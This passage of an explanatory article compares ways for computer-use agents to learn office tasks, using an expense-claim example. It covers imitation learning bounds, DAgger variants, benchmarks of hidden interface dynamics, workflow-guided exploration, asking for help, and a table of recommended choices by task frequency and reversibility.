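If the agent opens the mileage form by mistake, for example, the colleague's answer might be "click Back". Next time, the agent has an example to follow. With enough rounds, and under the paper's assumptions, the extra cost falls to roughly

$$uT\varepsilon$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the error rate on the states that the imitator visits, and $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately. $u$ is small when a mistake adds only a click or two, such as opening the wrong menu. But Submit locks the form, so clicking it too early can make $u$ as large as the whole task, and the guarantee is then no better than before.

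DAgger also needs an environment where the agent can make mistakes. It is a form of supervised exploration, so it supports the view that recordings of correct work may not be enough to train an agent.

Two recent studies adapted the idea to language-model agents that fix software bugs, using a stronger model as the expert. In *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections*, Lauffer, Deng and colleagues (2025) let the weaker model begin and had the expert take over at a random point. In one example, the weaker model failed for 29 turns to find a bug before the expert took over and fixed it. Models trained on these combined runs solved 13% to 14% more problems, in relative terms, than models trained on the expert's complete runs.

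In *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*, Li, Qiang and colleagues (2026) instead mixed the two models turn by turn and gradually reduced the expert's share. Their two agents solved 27.3% and 29.8% of the problems, each just under four percentage points more than the best alternative method. Neither study used human experts or an agent that clicks through applications.

The quadratic growth isn't inevitable, either. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) analysed imitators trained with logarithmic loss, a measure of error. They showed that recordings alone can keep the growth linear if the expert always acts the same way in the same state, the model can represent that behaviour, and it uses one set of parameters for all steps. If the total reward also stays the same however long the task is, the shortfall needn't grow with length at all. Their experiments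 with a simulated walker and an Atari game fit that prediction.

### Why an agent with notes is different

The bound doesn't directly apply to an agent that reads a skill, because it depends on the error rate, on the colleague's screens, of an agent trained to copy her clicks. An agent that reads a skill hasn't had that training. Its behavior on an unfamiliar screen depends largely on its general training, which has probably taught it what Back and Cancel do. It can also reread the skill and see that the current screen doesn't match.

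Hu and colleagues cite the quadratic bound when they discuss interfaces that change through updates and redesigns. This goes beyond the theorem, which assumes that the imitator and the expert use the same application. A redesign can cause errors even on the demonstrated route, without any earlier mistake by the agent.

A weaker parallel does hold, because an agent that strays from the demonstrated route may have nothing in its notes about where it has ended up. Lauffer and colleagues also point out that a language-model agent usually receives its own earlier reasoning and actions as input for the next step. A wrong turn therefore remains in its input even after it has gone back to the right page.

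### Rules that only acting can reveal

Some facts can't be in a recording, because they change between one attempt and the next. *Learn from Move*, from October 2026, tests agents on such facts with a benchmark called LatentGUIWorld. One of its tasks is to drag a shape into a matching outline. In the ordinary version, the shape follows the cursor exactly. In the harder version, the cursor's movement $\Delta u$ moves the shape by

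$$\Delta p = g\,\Delta u$$

where $g$ changes from one attempt to the next and doesn't appear on the screen. Suppose the outline is 100 pixels away. A recording made when $g$ was 1 would show a movement of 100 pixels, but if $g$ is now 0.5, that would take the shape only halfway. The agent has to move a little, compare the result with what it did, and correct itself.

A second task hides a message behind each of ten identical items and asks for a particular one. In the ordinary version, the agent only has to hover over the items to read them. In the harder version, the whole view also shifts by an unknown multiple of each movement. These are the success rates over 150 attempts per version:

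| Model | Drag, ordinary | Drag, hidden response | Ten items, ordinary | Ten items, hidden response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 100% | 2.0% | 100% | 56.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 100% | 0% | 100% | 1.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100% | 4.7% | 100% | 0.7% |
| LatentLearner-9B | 96.0% | 41.3% | 99.3% | 40.7% |

The large general models had no trouble looking for a hidden message, but they mostly failed when they had to work out how the interface responded to their movements.

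The researchers trained their small model, LatentLearner-9B, on 24,000 script-generated demonstrations of moving, looking and correcting across the benchmark's six tasks. This raised its overall success rate from 0.1% to 50.0%. When each phase of the demonstrations contained only one movement, the model reached 27.6%. A demonstration can therefore teach an agent how to explore even when it can't supply the answer. Trial-and-error practice then raised success on the harder drag task from 41.3% to 92.0%.

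An expense form is unlikely to change how far the mouse moves, but some of its project codes may have run out of budget this month. The colleague's recording can show the agent where to look up the remaining budget, which the agent then has to check for every claim. It can do that while filing the claim, without a separate exploration stage.

### Letting a demonstration limit the search

Developers can also use a recorded demonstration to narrow what an agent tries. *Reinforcement Learning on Web Interfaces Using Workflow-Guided Exploration* (Liu, Guu and colleagues, 2018) describes an early version of this idea. From a demonstration of forwarding an e-mail, the system might derive this workflow: click an e-mail title, click a "Forward" button, type an address into a text box, and click a "Send" button. The workflow doesn't specify which e-mail or address. The agent tries actions that fit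 each step and saves the successful attempts, and a neural network then learns from them.

One recorded click fits many descriptions. The system might describe it as a click near the word "Bob", which is too specific to the recording, or as a click on any block of the page, which allows almost any click. It keeps all the descriptions that fit and learns by trial which ones lead to success.

In the expense application, the simple count given earlier produced 64 million possible sequences of six clicks. If a workflow left three plausible controls at each step, there would be

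$$3^6 = 729$$

Liu and colleagues compared this approach with a network that first imitated the same demonstrations and then practised by trial and error:

| Task | Imitation, then practice | Workflow-guided exploration |
|---|---|---|
| Tick 5 to 12 named boxes | 0% | 84% |
| Fill in a form whose fields change order | 5% | 100% |
| Handle an e-mail inbox | 43% | 99% |
| Fill in a form whose layout changes | 99% | 100% |
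| Act on every matching social media post | 1% | 0% |

The imitator tended to click Submit before it had ticked all the boxes. Liu and colleagues suggest that Submit was the easiest part to learn because every demonstration included a click on it, while the boxes varied. An agent that did the same with expense claims would send the manager half-empty ones, even though it had only seen complete ones.

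These were tiny practice pages, and the networks had much less prior knowledge than current models. The workflow also limited the search to make it faster. The workflow ended with a click on the button that completed the task, so on a live account, every full attempt would have sent an e-mail.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (Amodei et al., 2016) proposed demonstrations as a safety measure. An agent could avoid exploring altogether by learning from an expert's near-optimal behaviour. If it still needed to learn more, developers could use the demonstrated behaviour as a baseline and limit how far the agent strays from it.

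It is hard to measure how far from the demonstrated route is too far. In the expense application, clicking Submit doesn't count as a departure because it is on the route, although the agent can't undo it, while opening the harmless mileage form does. A more useful limit would let the agent follow the recorded route up to the last step it can undo, explore side pages along the way, and click Submit only for a real claim.

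*SkillHarness* (2026) gives each skill a boundary that defines when the agent may safely use it. The system learns these boundaries by exploring without a user's task and extracting success patterns, lessons from failures and warnings about risk. For example, a colleague's recording could provide the steps for a train fare, and exploration in a test copy of the application could then show that those steps don't work for euros.

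A demonstration can also narrow a search too much, but demonstrations of related skills helped in the robotics study *Encore* (2026), in which an agent writes and revises programs for a robot with a gripper. For goals that no demonstration showed, the agent's first program worked at least some of the time in 18 of 30 cases with these demonstrations, compared with one case without them. In one case where demonstrations helped, the agent without them wrote 33 versions of its program, and none opened the drawer.

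When the goal was to put a plate on top of a cabinet, the agent with demonstrations concluded that no suitable grip existed and gave up after 11 versions. The agent without them kept searching for 23 versions, found a grip that worked and succeeded in all 50 test attempts. An office agent could make the same mistake if it assumed that the route a colleague demonstrated was the only one.

### Asking when the notes run out

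An agent that reaches the end of its notes could stop and ask for help, an old idea in research on safe exploration. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020) lists several earlier rules for when to ask, such as when a bad result is likely or when the current state doesn't resemble any the agent knows. The second rule suits an agent with a recording, because it can compare the live screen with the ones in its notes.

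Literature searches found no computer-use agent that asks for a new demonstration when it gets stuck. *VeriOS* (2025) comes closest. Its agent judges whether the current situation is normal, and must act if it is or ask the user a question if it isn't. Once the user answers, for example with "Click CLOSE", the agent must act without asking again at that step.

That works well for an unexpected dialog. For a rejected receipt, one answer wouldn't be enough, and it would be easier for the employee to show the agent the whole fix. Asking for a recording would interrupt her for longer, but she has to fix the claim anyway, and the agent would have a skill for the next rejected receipt.

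If nobody can demonstrate the repair, the agent has to rely on documents and trials. *NorthCUA Technical Report* describes a useful precaution in which one agent explores and drafts instructions, then a separate agent follows them in a fresh trial and checks whether they have the claimed effect. If the instructions are supposed to preserve text in an exported PDF, for example, the second agent searches the PDF for a phrase. Yoon and colleagues warn that their tests don't show their system, which learns from manuals, is safe to use without restrictions. They recommend limited permissions, activity logs and the user's confirmation before sensitive actions.

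### Choosing for a particular task

Whether a recording is worth making depends on how often the task comes up. If recording a claim and checking the skill takes 15 extra minutes and each later claim saves five, the time is recovered after three later claims. If the task comes up only once a year, the person who could demonstrate it might as well do it themselves.

An agent may explore only where its actions can be undone. When the interface changes often, exact steps become less useful and brief exploration becomes more useful. A human demonstrator helps most when the task depends on rules that the screen doesn't show. No experiment has compared all the choices below, so they are judgements based on separate evidence.

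| How often | Can the agent undo the result? | Interface | Demonstrator | Sensible choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Often | No | Stable | Available | Record a real task and skip exploration |
| Often | No | Changes often | Available | Record a real task, and let the agent look around but stop before the final click |
| Often | No | Either | None | Read the manual, explore in a test copy, and have a person confirm the final click |
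| Often | Yes | Stable | Available | Record the task, and explore only for variants that the recording leaves out |
| Often | Yes | Changes often | Available | Explore again after each update, and record again when the organisation's rules change |
| Often | Yes | Either | None | Explore on sample files, test the notes and keep them |
| Rarely | Yes | Either | Either | Let the agent attempt the task directly |
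| Rarely | No | Either | Available | Have the person do the task |
| Rarely | No | Either | None | Read the manual, and have a person confirm each consequential step |
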